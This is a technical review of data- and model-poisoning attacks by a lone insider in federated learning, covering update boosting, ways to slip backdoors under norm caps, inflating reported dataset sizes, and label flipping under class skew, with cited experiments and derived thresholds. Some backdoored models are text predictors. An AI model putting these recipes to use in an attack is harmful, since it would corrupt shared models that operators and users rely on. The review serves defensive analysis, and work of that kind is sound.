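Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) assume exactly one malicious client in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their main experiments have ten clients that all train in every round, so they resemble a small group of organisations more than a phone network. They also ran a version with 100 clients, ten of which train in each round. Both versions use IID data, so the results cannot show how label skew affects the attack.

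In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing and footwear, the insider tried to make the model label one particular sandal as a sneaker. This is a narrower goal than a backdoor that works on every green car. The insider trained on that picture with the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten, the inverse of its weight in the average. The shared model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.63 at round 2, 0.93 at round 3 and 0.99 at round 4, and the model still reached good accuracy on other pictures. When the insider instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its data and did not multiply its update, the attack had no effect.

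Bhagoji and colleagues also found a way to estimate the term that model replacement drops. An insider that took part in the previous round knows its own update and the shared model before and after that round, so it can work out the honest clients' combined contribution by subtraction. It then assumes they will make the same contribution again and starts its own training from where that would leave the model. This raised the confidence at round 2 from 0.63 to 0.82, and at round 3 from 0.93 to 0.98.

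This estimate might work especially well for an insider among hospitals with uneven data, because the same hospitals, with the same class mixes, train in every round. It might work less well when clients are selected at random, because the honest contributions then come from different clients each round. These are predictions from how the method works, as Bhagoji and colleagues tested it only on IID data.

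The two research groups criticised each other's attacks, and each group's own results support the other's criticism. Bhagoji and colleagues say that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, backdoors planted early by model replacement faded quickly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack needs the insider in every round, because the model soon forgets the wrong label. In the 100-client version of the sandal attack, the wrong label was missing in some rounds that had only honest participants.

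### Capping the length of an update

Both attacks rely on the server accepting updates of any size. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a server that does not. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. Norm-bounding with a cap of S changes each update as follows:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/S)}$$

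The shared model can be drawn as a point, and each update as an arrow starting there. The cap is a sphere of radius S around the point. If an arrow extends past the sphere, the server shortens it to end on the surface, keeping its direction. It leaves shorter arrows unchanged. With two parameters and a cap of 2.5, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.5, 2). If the insider multiplies the same update by 30, to (90, 120), it also becomes (1.5, 2).

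If the server caps the length of each update at S, an insider with weight λ can move the shared model by at most λS in one round. Sun and colleagues had 30 clients per round, so with equal weights their caps of 3, 5 and 10 allow shifts of up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a cap of 3 barely interferes with honest training. Under that cap, the insider can move the model by at most 0.1, which is 1.5 times the 0.067 shift from an honest update of length 2.

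The cap limits the shift in one round, but an insider that returns can push again. Over T rounds with m of N clients in each, it expects Tm/N appearances, and each one allows a shift of S/m if the weights are equal. The expected total is

$$\frac{Tm}{N}\times\frac{S}{m} = \frac{TS}{N}$$

The size of the round cancels out. The table applies this to the four federations used earlier to calculate participation.

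| Federation | Picked per round | Rounds | Largest shift in one round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hospitals | 5 | 50 | 0.2 S | 10 S |
| 100 simulated clients | 10 | 50 | 0.1 S | 0.5 S |
| 34,000 simulated clients | 50 | 500 | 0.02 S | 0.015 S |
| 1,000,000 phones | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 S | 0.001 S |

The totals are upper limits because they assume that every push goes in the same direction and that honest training undoes none of it. Even so, under the same cap, a hospital's limit is 10,000 times a phone's. A cap that makes a lone phone harmless may do little to stop a hospital that pushes slowly for 50 rounds.

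### What the cap stopped

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST digits from 3,383 writers, with about 100 images per writer and 30 writers per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by 30 chosen writers, about 300 images in total, as 1s. The clients' data differed because of natural variation in handwriting, not simulated label skew. Honest clients could also hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted images, which earlier attack studies had not allowed.

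The attacker knew the cap S on an update's length, so it searched for a backdoored model within S/30 of the current shared model, assuming clients of equal size. To do this, it repeatedly trained the model and pulled the result back inside that distance. It then multiplied the update by 30, which kept its length at or below S. With a cap of 3, the backdoored model had to lie within 0.1 of the current shared model.

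The researchers tested two percentages of malicious users:

| Malicious users | Malicious updates | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (about 112) | One per round | A cap of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A cap of 5 did not, but adding noise helped. |
| 0.33% (about 11) | One every ten rounds | The attack weakened, both with no cap and with a cap of 10. |

They conclude that the attack becomes less effective once malicious users fall below 1%. A single insider would be 0.03% of these users and would take part about once in 113 rounds, so the attack should be even less effective, though they did not test that case. They also found that attacking on a fixed schedule was only slightly more effective than random selection.

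The noise is a small random number that the server adds to each parameter to blur whatever the insider planted. Sun and colleagues used far less noise than a formal privacy guarantee would need. They give 0.025 as the variance of the noise in the text but as its standard deviation in a caption. The noise is typically more than six times larger under the first reading, so anyone copying the defence would have to check the code.

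*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. On EMNIST, attack success reached about 88% after 300 rounds with no defence, and a cap of 5 with noise cut it to 16%. On Reddit comments, attack success was still between 60% and 70% for three different backdoors with a cap of 10. On tweets, it was 43% with a cap of 15, and adding noise reduced it to 35%. These results give no reason to expect the defence to protect text models as well as it did digit models.

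The earlier word-prediction work also capped the length of updates, in rounds of 1,000 clients. With a cap of 15, five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates longer than the cap allowed. The attack remained effective when the attacker held at least 50 clients in the round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues present this as a weakness of the defence, because tighter caps and stronger noise also damaged the main task. The same result is fairly reassuring for an operator facing a lone insider.

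A cap also removes much of the benefit of tampering with the update itself. *RoFL* (2021) found that, under a cap, data poisoning reached at least 60% of the attack success of model poisoning. Without a cap, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found data poisoning far weaker than model poisoning, because nothing made up for the insider's small weight.

### Claiming more data

The largest shift, λS, also depends on the insider's weight, which the cap on length does not limit. In FedAvg, the weight is based on the number of examples a client reports. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the server cannot check this number without seeing the data, and calls the resulting exploit the weight attack.

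If the smallest of the three hospitals claims 900 scans instead of 100, its weight rises from 10% to 50%. In a round of 30 clients with 100 images each, an insider that claims 2,900 images gets half the weight. With a cap of 3 on each update, it could then move the shared model by 1.5 instead of 0.1. This lie would not work against Sun and colleagues' capped rule, which ignores data sizes, but it would work against a server that caps updates and then weights them by the reported counts.

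The insider has to report a dataset size that looks plausible. In *UA-FedRec* (2022), an attack on federated news recommendation, malicious clients report the average size of their own datasets plus up to four standard deviations. In one of the two test datasets, users have 3.14 samples on average with a standard deviation of 3.00, so the largest reported size would be 15, almost five times the average. The biggest honest user has 62. In the other, the largest reported size would be 204, almost nine times the average of 23, and the biggest honest user has 691. A lone insider has only its own dataset size to work from, so its standard deviation would be zero and it would have to estimate the typical spread another way.

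A simple check for impossible counts would miss such inflated counts. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) multiplied the malicious clients' counts by up to ten, and they stayed below the largest honest count. Defences that trusted the reported counts were vulnerable to these attacks.

A server can avoid the problem by weighting every client equally, which existing defences typically do after removing suspicious clients, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025). But equal weighting raises the smallest hospital's weight from a tenth to a third, even if it reports its count honestly. A server could instead keep size-based weights and cap the count it accepts from any one client.

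### Backdoors short enough to fit

Some backdoors need a shorter update than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared variants of the pasta sentence, using a scaling factor of 80. Making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while changing the completion to the rarer word "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

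With a cap of 15, the server would shrink the first update, which uses the common trigger, to 28% of its length, and the "tastes" update, which uses the rarer trigger, to 56%. This would effectively reduce the insider's scaling factor from 80 to about 22 and 45, respectively. Full replacement needs a factor of about 100, so the first update would move the shared model less than a quarter of the way to the backdoored one, and the second almost half.

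*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses edge cases, which are inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever appear in the training or test data. In one example, the attacker labels a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane as a truck. Few honest clients hold such pictures, so honest training does little to correct the wrong label.

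Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a cap on update size may not be enough. Most neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change that causes a wrong answer. They prove that, under mild conditions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a network by changing its parameters by at most a constant times the size of the input change. The constant depends on the case, so the theorem does not identify a safe cap.

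Wang and colleagues report successful attacks on image, handwriting and text models when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious. The servers they attacked capped updates, added small amounts of noise or used some of the robust aggregation rules. They also succeeded with data poisoning alone, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Bhagoji and colleagues had found ineffective for a single client without boosting. They do not claim that their attacks defeat every defence.

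This shows that caps do not always stop backdoors, but it does not show that a single phone can get past a cap. Among Sun and colleagues' 3,383 writers, 0.5% to 1% would be 17 to 34 people, but in a federation of 100 clients, 1% is one insider.

The two papers also chose different targets. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correct examples of the images under attack, while Wang and colleagues chose inputs that honest clients almost never have. Clipping works well when other clients' updates can repair the damage between the rounds the insider joins, but much less well when the insider is almost the only client with examples of the target.

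## Which classes the insider's own data put within reach

The easiest attack on an ordinary class is label flipping. The insider relabels its examples of class c as another class, t, and then trains as instructed. The attack's success depends on how many correctly labelled examples of c the honest clients hold, and therefore on the insider's class share. The calculations about class share in this section follow from the FedAvg formula and the Dirichlet recipe and do not come from a published study.

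### When the false label outweighs the true one

Assume that every client takes part in every round and makes one training step on all its data. The loss ℓ_i measures how wrong the model is on example i, and a training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss by a step size s. Client k averages over its n_k examples, so its update is

$$\Delta_k = -\frac{s}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} \nabla \ell_i$$

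FedAvg multiplies this update by n_k/n. The n_k cancels, and the shared model moves by

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k = -\frac{s}{n}\sum_{\text{all } i} \nabla \ell_i$$

This is exactly the step that a single computer would take if it held everybody's data.

The insider's mislabelled examples therefore compete directly with the honest clients' correct ones. Let a be the insider's share of class c, and suppose it counts each mislabelled example w times (w is a plain multiplier, unrelated to the model w_t). Of the total weight on class-c inputs, the honest clients supply 1 − a with the true label and the insider supplies wa with the false one. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best-fitting model gives each label a probability equal to its share of the weight:

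$$P(t \mid \text{input of class } c) = \frac{wa}{wa + 1 - a}$$

The false label outweighs the true one when this exceeds one half, which happens when

$$w > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a class has 5,000 images, an insider with 500 of them has a = 0.1. There are nine correctly labelled images for each mislabelled one, so w must exceed 9 for the model to choose the false label. If the insider has 3,000, a = 0.6 and the other clients hold only 2,000, so any w above 0.67 is enough. At w = 1, this insider could discard almost a third of its images of the class and the model would still choose the false label. The model gives the false label a probability equal to a when w = 1, so the first insider would lower the model's confidence without changing its answers.

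An insider can count its examples more than once in several ways. If it copies each mislabelled image w times and reports the larger dataset to a server that weights clients by size, the formula holds as it stands. Raising the weight of those images in its own loss works less well, because training code usually divides by the total weight. If class c makes up a fraction f of the insider's shard, a nominal weight of w then has an effective value of

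$$\frac{w}{fw + 1 - f}$$

which can never exceed 1/f. An insider with a tenth of class c, for whom that class is also a tenth of the shard, would need a nominal weight of 81 to achieve an effective weight of 9. Put another way, the insider can win by reweighting alone only if its whole shard contains more examples than the honest clients have of class c.

Weighting all clients equally, instead of by size as in FedAvg, puts more classes within reach of a small client that specialises in them, because each of its images counts for more. In the illustrative alpha 0.1 split, client 10 has 1,750 images, including 650 of the 5,000 in class 2. Under FedAvg its share of class 2 is 13% and w must exceed 6.7, but reweighting cannot lift the effective value of w above 2.7. If the server weights all ten clients equally, client 10's effective share of class 2 rises to 32%, the threshold falls to 2.1,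 and a nominal weight of about 6.6 is enough.

### How often skew hands one client a majority

An insider that holds more than half of a class's examples can win without any overweighting. If the experimenter divides each class among K clients by a symmetric Dirichlet draw, one client's share of a class follows a Beta distribution with parameters alpha and (K − 1) × alpha. The table gives the chance that the share of a client chosen in advance exceeds one half. The last column treats the ten classes as independent because each is divided by a separate draw.

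| Clients | Alpha | Majority of one given class | Majority of at least one of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 18.8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 7.1% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.7% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The number of clients matters as much as alpha. An insider among five hospitals under mild skew has about the same chance of a majority as one among ten under extreme skew. With 100 clients, as in many published simulations, an insider rarely has a majority even at alpha 0.1.

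More skew does not always help the insider, because extreme skew gives it almost all of a few classes and very little of the others. With ten clients, the insider has a 22% chance of holding more than a tenth of a given class under extreme skew (alpha 0.1) and a 38% chance under mild skew (alpha 0.9). An insider that counts its examples nine times therefore has, on average, about two classes within reach at alpha 0.1 and nearly four at alpha 0.9.

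All of this concerns one class at a time. For backdoors, it matters more how closely the insider's whole class mix resembles the federation's. The insider cannot compute a from its own data alone, because it would have to infer how many examples the others hold.

### Where the one-step picture breaks

The condition assumes that the insider's examples of class c look like everyone else's. If the insider is a hospital whose scanner gives its images a distinctive look, it may hold nearly all the scans with that look, even if it holds only a tenth of the class. The model then learns the false label for that hospital's scans at almost any weight, and its predictions for scans from elsewhere barely change.

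The threshold is lower for inputs that resemble class t, because honest examples of t also add weight to the false label. If they add a weight of h for every unit of class c at such inputs, the threshold becomes (1 − a − h)/a. With a = 0.1 and h = 0.3, it drops from 9 to 6. This agrees with *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023), which argues that flipping is more likely to succeed between two classes whose examples lie close together in the model's internal features. It describes an attacker that uses the shared model to find the centre of each class and picks the nearest class as the target. This method assumes IID clients, and an insider with examples of only two or three classes has far fewer centres to compare.

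When the server picks only some clients each round, the insider's influence on a class depends on its share of that class's data among the clients picked. An insider with a tenth of a class's data may be the only picked client that holds any in one round, and not be picked in the next. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the rounds, especially the last few.

The one-step assumption is the least realistic, since real clients take many steps before reporting back. As the insider's local copy learns the false label, its loss on those examples shrinks, and extra weight adds less and less. Honest clients also drift towards their own class mixes, and those without class c may unlearn it. *Poison to Detect* (2025) has clients deliberately mislabel part of their rarest class as a detection test. It argues from scaling laws that, with four to seven local passes, the drift outweighs the effect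 of the false labels when clients differ strongly. The paper gives no value for the constant in its bound, so its argument does not show how much skew this takes.

### One mislabelling client among fifty

The best-known experiments on label flipping use even data, so every client has the same mix of classes. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds, and each made one pass over its data. The malicious clients' only attack was to relabel every example they held of a source class as a target class.

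The one malicious client makes up 2% of this federation and holds 2% of each class, so by the condition above it would need a weight of 49. It used a weight of 1 and had almost no effect. When it relabelled dogs as cats, the model's recall on dogs (the percentage of dogs it labels correctly) did not fall. Recall fell by 0.12 points for trousers relabelled as dresses and by 0.61 points for coats relabelled as shirts, and it rose by a point for shirts relabelled as T-shirts.

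With more malicious clients, damage appeared long before they held half the class.

| Malicious clients, of 50 | Loss of recall on dogs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 25.4 |
| 15 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 69.2 |

Random selection explains part of this. When 15 of the 50 clients are malicious, about 15% of rounds pick at least three of them among the five clients, which gives them a majority. Dogs that look like cats would also be misclassified as cats early.

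Tolpegin and colleagues found that the pairs of classes a clean model confuses most were not the most vulnerable, contrary to their expectation. Their clean CIFAR-10 model misclassified 200 dogs as cats and only 16 aeroplanes as birds, yet aeroplanes were the most damaged class at most percentages of malicious clients. With 15 malicious clients, trousers lost 40 points of recall to dresses, while shirts lost 20 to T-shirts, although the clean model misclassified six times as many shirts as T-shirts as it did trousers as dresses. They conclude that finding the most vulnerable pair may be hard for an attacker.

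That conclusion fits the data only loosely. Recall on dogs started lower than recall on aeroplanes, so it had fewer points to lose, and it had already reached zero with 20 malicious clients. The 73-point loss on aeroplanes at the same percentage of malicious clients may reflect their higher starting recall. In a second set of results, the three CIFAR-10 pairs each lost between 6.1 and 6.3 points. The ranking of pairs is therefore unstable, and it is based on only three pairs per dataset.

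The timing results are more informative about a lone insider. Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs whose final round included at least one malicious client with runs whose final round had none.

| Source class and false label | Recall, final round honest | Recall, malicious client in final round |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane as bird | 82.5% | 73.9% |
| Car as truck | 89.4% | 77.3% |
| Dog as cat | 73.1% | 57.5% |
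| Trousers as dress | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Coat as shirt | 89.6% | 51.5% |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 73.2% | 49.8% |

In the default setting, five of the 50 clients are malicious, and 83% of the rounds that include any malicious client include exactly one. That client holds a fifth of the class's examples among the five clients picked. The one-step calculation gives the false label a probability of only 0.2 in such a round, yet coats lost 38 points. Either a full pass of local training gives one client far more influence than its share of the examples would, or damage from earlier rounds had not yet worn off.

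The model recovered quickly when malicious clients stopped after round 75, and usually ended with the same recall as a model that nobody had attacked. An insider picked for one round in ten would therefore need luck to be picked in the last few rounds, while a hospital that trains in every round is sure to take part in them.

### Label mass in a generative model

A related formula covers models that generate images. A conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce an image of whichever class the user asks for, by training a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, study clients that relabel images of a source class s as a target class t, so that a request for t yields images of s. They write the amount of label mass moved as

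$$\Delta = \alpha_{\text{mal}}\, p\, r\, \Pi_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\Pi_t + \Delta}$$

α_mal is the fraction of clients that are malicious (not the Dirichlet parameter), p is the fraction of source examples that those clients relabel, and r is the factor by which they overweight the relabeled examples, the same quantity as w above. Π_s and Π_t are the fractions of all the data that belong to classes s and t. The result, β, is the fraction of the material labeled t that really belongs to s.

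When a generator is asked for a 2, it produces 3s in proportion to the 3s labeled as 2 in its training data, so the mislabeled images don't need to be a majority. A classifier has to choose one label for each image, so its prediction changes only when the false label outscores the true one.

The formula treats every malicious client as average. For a single insider with skewed data, the natural change is to replace α_mal with the insider's class share a. With two equally large classes and every source example relabelled, one average client out of 50 gives a β of 2%, or 9% if it overweights fivefold. One client with 60% of the source class gives 37.5%, or 75% with the same overweighting. Shah and Ghosh's experiments need 30 malicious clients out of 50 to reach those two values. The substitution is this report's own, and Shah and Ghosh did not test it.

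They also argue that the attack is hard to notice. For small β, the poisoning narrows the gap between the source class and the poisoned target class by an amount proportional to β, but it moves the poisoned target class away from the true one by an amount proportional only to β². Halving β would therefore halve the damage and cut the visible shift in the target class to a quarter.

Their measurements support the first half of this better than the second. All 50 clients took part in every round, and between 5 and 50 of them were malicious. On handwritten characters without overweighting, the measure of how far the target class was from the truth jumped from 0.4 to 39.9 with five malicious clients, fell to 23.0 with ten, and reached 82.1 when all 50 were malicious. A quadratic curve would have risen slowly at first. The gap between the two classes did not shrink until 15 clients were malicious.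 With the fewest malicious clients, the case closest to one average insider, there was a clear sign of tampering but no measurable damage.

An operator has to check each class to see the attack. With heavy poisoning (β of 0.83) on the same characters, the standard score for image quality, where lower is better, rose only from 28.4 to 30.1 over all classes, but from 31.7 to 89.4 for the target class. Shah and Ghosh object that the defender does not know which pair of classes to watch. But the defender can score a class without guessing the source class, so they need one score per label and some real images of each class for comparison.

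### Label flipping on uneven data

Most studies that flip labels on uneven data were designed to test defences, and few show what the attacker's own class mix contributed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, come closer than most because they report accuracy for each class. They trained a small model on MNIST digits with 20 clients, five of which were malicious and relabelled their 5s as 8s. In the uneven version, the clients formed four groups of five, and each client drew 90% of its data from the classes its group favoured. The server used one of four robust aggregation rules, including FLTrust, which weights each client by how well its update agrees with one the server computes on a small clean dataset.

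| Rule | Digit 5, even data | Digit 5, uneven | Digit 8, uneven | Digit 9, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 60% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 57% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 53% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The article's prose gives the 24% for digit 5 instead. Without any attack, plain FedAvg on even data reached 60% on digit 5. Label flipping may not explain the collapse of digit 5 under skew, because digit 9, which nobody attacked, also collapsed under three of the four rules. Skew combined with these rules can evidently erase a class that is not under attack. Li and colleagues did not run the uneven split without an attacker, or run plain FedAvg on it, so their figures cannot separate the effect of label flipping from that of skew combined with these rules.

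The malicious clients also always came from the same group. To test whether class share mattered, the experimenters would have had to move the attack to a group with more or fewer 5s and keep everything else fixed.

More recent studies leave the same gap. *AntiFLipper* (2025) tests its defence only with 40% of clients malicious and a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and states that its evidence does not cover stronger skew, such as 0.1. It also acknowledges that an honest client with a severe class imbalance may look just like a label flipper. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker that relabels every example of the source class and trains normally, which amounts to a weight of 1. Their defence learns what honest updates look like during early rounds that it assumes have no attackers, so a member who is malicious from the start violates that assumption.

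*BRFID* (2026) studies network intrusion detection with three clients that hold uneven data, one of them malicious. The insider reverses the labels on a chosen fraction of its examples, so its model learns to classify attack traffic as harmless. Each client contributes 100 decision trees to a shared forest instead of averaging parameters, so the insider supplies a third of the trees however much attack traffic it holds. If the forest decides by simple majority and all the insider's trees are wrong, an attack goes undetected when more than 50 of the 200 honest trees also miss it. The insider's share of a class still matters, but only because it affects how well the honest clients can learn that class from their own data.

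None of these experiments varies one client's share of an ordinary class while keeping the data, the participation and the attack fixed, so the majority condition is untested in the form given above. A direct test would need to move images of one class step by step from the honest clients to the insider, with about ten clients that all take part in every round.

### Withholding a class

An insider that holds most of a class can also harm it without falsifying anything, by leaving those examples out of its training. In the one-step calculation, this is decisive only if the insider holds the whole class, so that withholding the examples removes the class entirely. If there are ten equal classes and the insider withholds 60% of one, that class shrinks from 10% of the pooled data to 4.3%, but every remaining example still has the correct label.

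The closest evidence comes from a study of an outside attacker who blocks other clients' messages. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) gave a target class to a small group of clients, the holders, and measured accuracy on that class after an attacker dropped some of the holders' updates. The digits experiment had 100 clients and the clothing experiment had 60, and the server picked ten per round. The target class made up 50% to 60% of each holder's data, and every holder had the same amount of it, so dropping a third of the holders removed a third of the class's data. The table gives the final accuracy on the target class when the attacker knew the holders from the start.

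| Data | Clients holding the class | None dropped | A third dropped | Two thirds dropped | All dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9 | 66% | 50% | 23% | 0% |
| Digits | 12 | 78% | 61% | 31% | 0% |
| Digits | 15 | 80% | 66% | 40% | 0% |
| Clothing | 15 | 55% | 32% | 9% | 0% |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 15 | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Dropping the same number of clients at random changed these figures by a few points at most in most cases, so the damage came from losing the holders. That damage was far larger than the one-step calculation predicts for partial losses. Training length probably explains much of the difference. The models had reached only 53% to 80% on the target class without any attack, so they were still learning it, and fewer examples slowed that learning.

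The last column applies to an insider that is the only holder of a class, since withholding the whole class has the same effect on the training data as blocking everyone who holds it. The attack still works if it starts late. When the attacker watched unencrypted traffic during the early rounds to identify the holders and then blocked all of them, final accuracy on the class was between 0% and 2%, even though the model had begun to learn it.

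There is no direct measurement for an insider that is one of several clients holding a class. The smallest group Severi and colleagues dropped in this experiment was three clients out of nine. If nine clients held equal shares of a class, one client withholding its data would remove 11% of the class.

The cap on update length described earlier does little against blocking because there is no oversized update to shorten. On the digits task with 15 holders and a cap of 1, accuracy on the target class fell from 80% to 59% when the attacker blocked seven holders, and to 66% when seven malicious clients sent boosted updates trained on false labels. Doing both reduced it to 40%. Without a cap, the boosted updates did more damage than the blocking.

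Severi and colleagues propose a defence that picks clients more often when the rounds they joined improved accuracy on the threatened class. It works well against an outside attacker but could backfire against an insider that holds most of the class, because such a client could train honestly for a while, raise its chance of selection, and then start relabelling its examples.

### Rare inputs

The majority condition applies to any recognisable kind of input, and a client with a tiny share of a class can hold nearly all the examples of one kind within it. For example, an insider could hold only 1% of all aeroplane pictures but every picture of a Southwest Airlines plane, the target in one of Wang and colleagues' attacks. For those pictures, a is 1 and the threshold is 0, and the only opposition is indirect, from honest clients' pictures of similar-looking aeroplanes.

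Wang and colleagues came closest to testing how the attacker's share of the rare examples affects the attack. They gave the attacker 100%, 50% or 10% of these examples and the rest to honest clients, who labelled theirs correctly. The one-step condition gives thresholds for w of 0, 1 and 9, respectively. On all five tasks, which covered images, handwriting and text, the attack weakened as the honest clients' share grew, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker held half.

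The direction of the result fits the condition, but partial participation probably helped the attacker too. In a related experiment on the image task, ten honest clients held Southwest pictures. With 200 clients and ten picked per round, an attacker that is picked would be the only client in its round with such pictures about 62% of the time. It would then hold 100% of the Southwest pictures in that round, even if it held only half of those in the whole federation.

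The attack's strength also depended on the attacker's mix of ordinary and rare pictures. The attack was weak when the attacker's training data had too few rare pictures or nothing but rare pictures. It did well when rare pictures made up more than half of the data but not all of it.

These results are weak evidence of what an insider can do with its own shard, because the rare examples came from outside the clients' data. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of Southwest planes, so Wang and colleagues collected some separately and added them to the attacker's data. A real insider could do the same with pictures from the web. Its shard limits which ordinary classes it can make the model misclassify by relabelling, but it can collect examples of a rare kind of input itself, and its share of those examples is high as long as the honest clients have none.

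## Whether uneven data help or hinder a backdoor

A trigger backdoor usually has to work on inputs of every class. An insider whose shard contains only two or three classes can teach the model the trigger only on those, so skew that helps the insider flip one class's labels may hinder a backdoor. Zawad and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They call skew both a redemption and a curse because it weakens a careless attack, but a careful attacker can regain much of the lost effectiveness.

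### Half of every round

| Data | Task | Training examples | Clients | Picked per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 49,644 | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sent140 | Tweets, positive or negative | 6,553 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, ten classes | 50,000 | 200 | 20 | 500 |

In the main experiments, half of the clients in each round were malicious. They used a distributed attack, in which each colluding client plants part of the trigger, and poisoned half of the examples in each training batch. If clients held similar amounts of data, about a quarter of the data used to train each new shared model was poisoned.

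A lone insider could not come close to that. In a CIFAR-10 round it would be one client of 20, so poisoning half its shard would affect 2.5% of that round's data. It would also have to plant the whole trigger alone. Because these experiments used a far stronger attacker, applying their results to one insider is an inference, and the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

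The malicious clients did not boost their updates. When Zawad and colleagues tried multiplying the updates by five or ten, attack success rose only slightly and main-task accuracy fell. Boosting adds little when half the clients in a round are already malicious, but a lone insider would probably depend on it.

### Lower and less predictable success

The researchers first varied the Heterogeneity Index from 0 (no limit on a client's classes) to 1 (one class per client). At each level they did ten runs with different class mixes for the malicious clients. As skew grew, the median attack success rate fell and the spread between runs widened. They got consistent results when they simulated skew with Dirichlet and Gaussian sampling instead.

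Their explanation is that a client with few classes overfits to the features of those classes, which then outweigh the trigger. The experiment cannot confirm this, because raising the index changes the honest clients' data as well as the attackers'. The index is also a coarse measure for the tweets, which have two classes, so it can only be 0 or 1.

In a second experiment, the researchers separated the two influences by keeping the honest clients' data fixed and giving the malicious clients 25 different class mixes in turn. They set the index at 0.2 for FEMNIST, which allows about 50 of the 62 classes per client, at 0 for the tweets and at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Average success over 20 attack rounds varied considerably between mixes on all three datasets.

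Zawad and colleagues then varied the number of malicious clients and the total amount of poisoned data, and found no clear pattern in the effect of either. Two other published attacks gave the same result on the image datasets. They conclude that the mix of classes in the attackers' data matters more than the number of attackers. A more cautious reading is that differences between mixes were large enough to hide the effect of the number of attackers.

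### How far a shard is from the overall mix

To predict which mixes work, Zawad and colleagues measured the distance between the malicious clients' class mix and the mix of all the training data. They used the chi-squared distance:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here c is the number of classes, O_i is the fraction of the malicious data in class i, and E_i is the fraction of all the training data in class i. With ten classes of equal size, every E_i is 0.1, and three shards would have the following scores.

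- A shard with a tenth of its examples in each class scores 0, because every O_i equals E_i.
- A shard split evenly over five classes has O_i = 0.2 for those and 0 for the rest. Every term is 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1, and the ten terms add up to 1.
- A shard split evenly over two classes has two terms of 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and eight terms of 0.1, which add up to 4.

A shard split evenly over k of the ten classes scores 10/k − 1, so a single-class shard scores 9. The score does not depend on the number of examples. In the illustrative splits given earlier, the ten clients score between 1.9 and 4.4 at alpha 0.1 and between 0.5 and 1.5 at alpha 0.9.

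Across the 25 mixes, attack success fell as the chi-squared distance grew, and results varied less at small distances. Attackers with a low distance could outdo attackers with more poisoned data and a higher distance. Four other measures of the gap between two distributions worked about as well, so the result does not depend on the chi-squared formula.

### Attackers with the wrong picture

An attacker must know the overall mix to match it, so Zawad and colleagues suggest that the server could publish a false one. In their test, malicious clients built their data to match a false mix at a set distance from the true one. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

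| Distance between false and true mix | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sent140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 18% | 10% |

The paper's text reports a smaller drop in what looks like a similar test. In the text, a false mix at a distance of about 0.8 reduced average success from 80% to 46%, while the table's averages are 22% at 0.7 and 17% at 0.9. Success falls in both, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

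The same distance can also reflect different degrees of imbalance, depending on the number of classes. With two equal classes, the largest possible distance is 1, and a distance of 0.9 means that about 97% of the malicious tweets share one sentiment. With ten equal classes, a shard spread evenly over five of them has a distance of 1.

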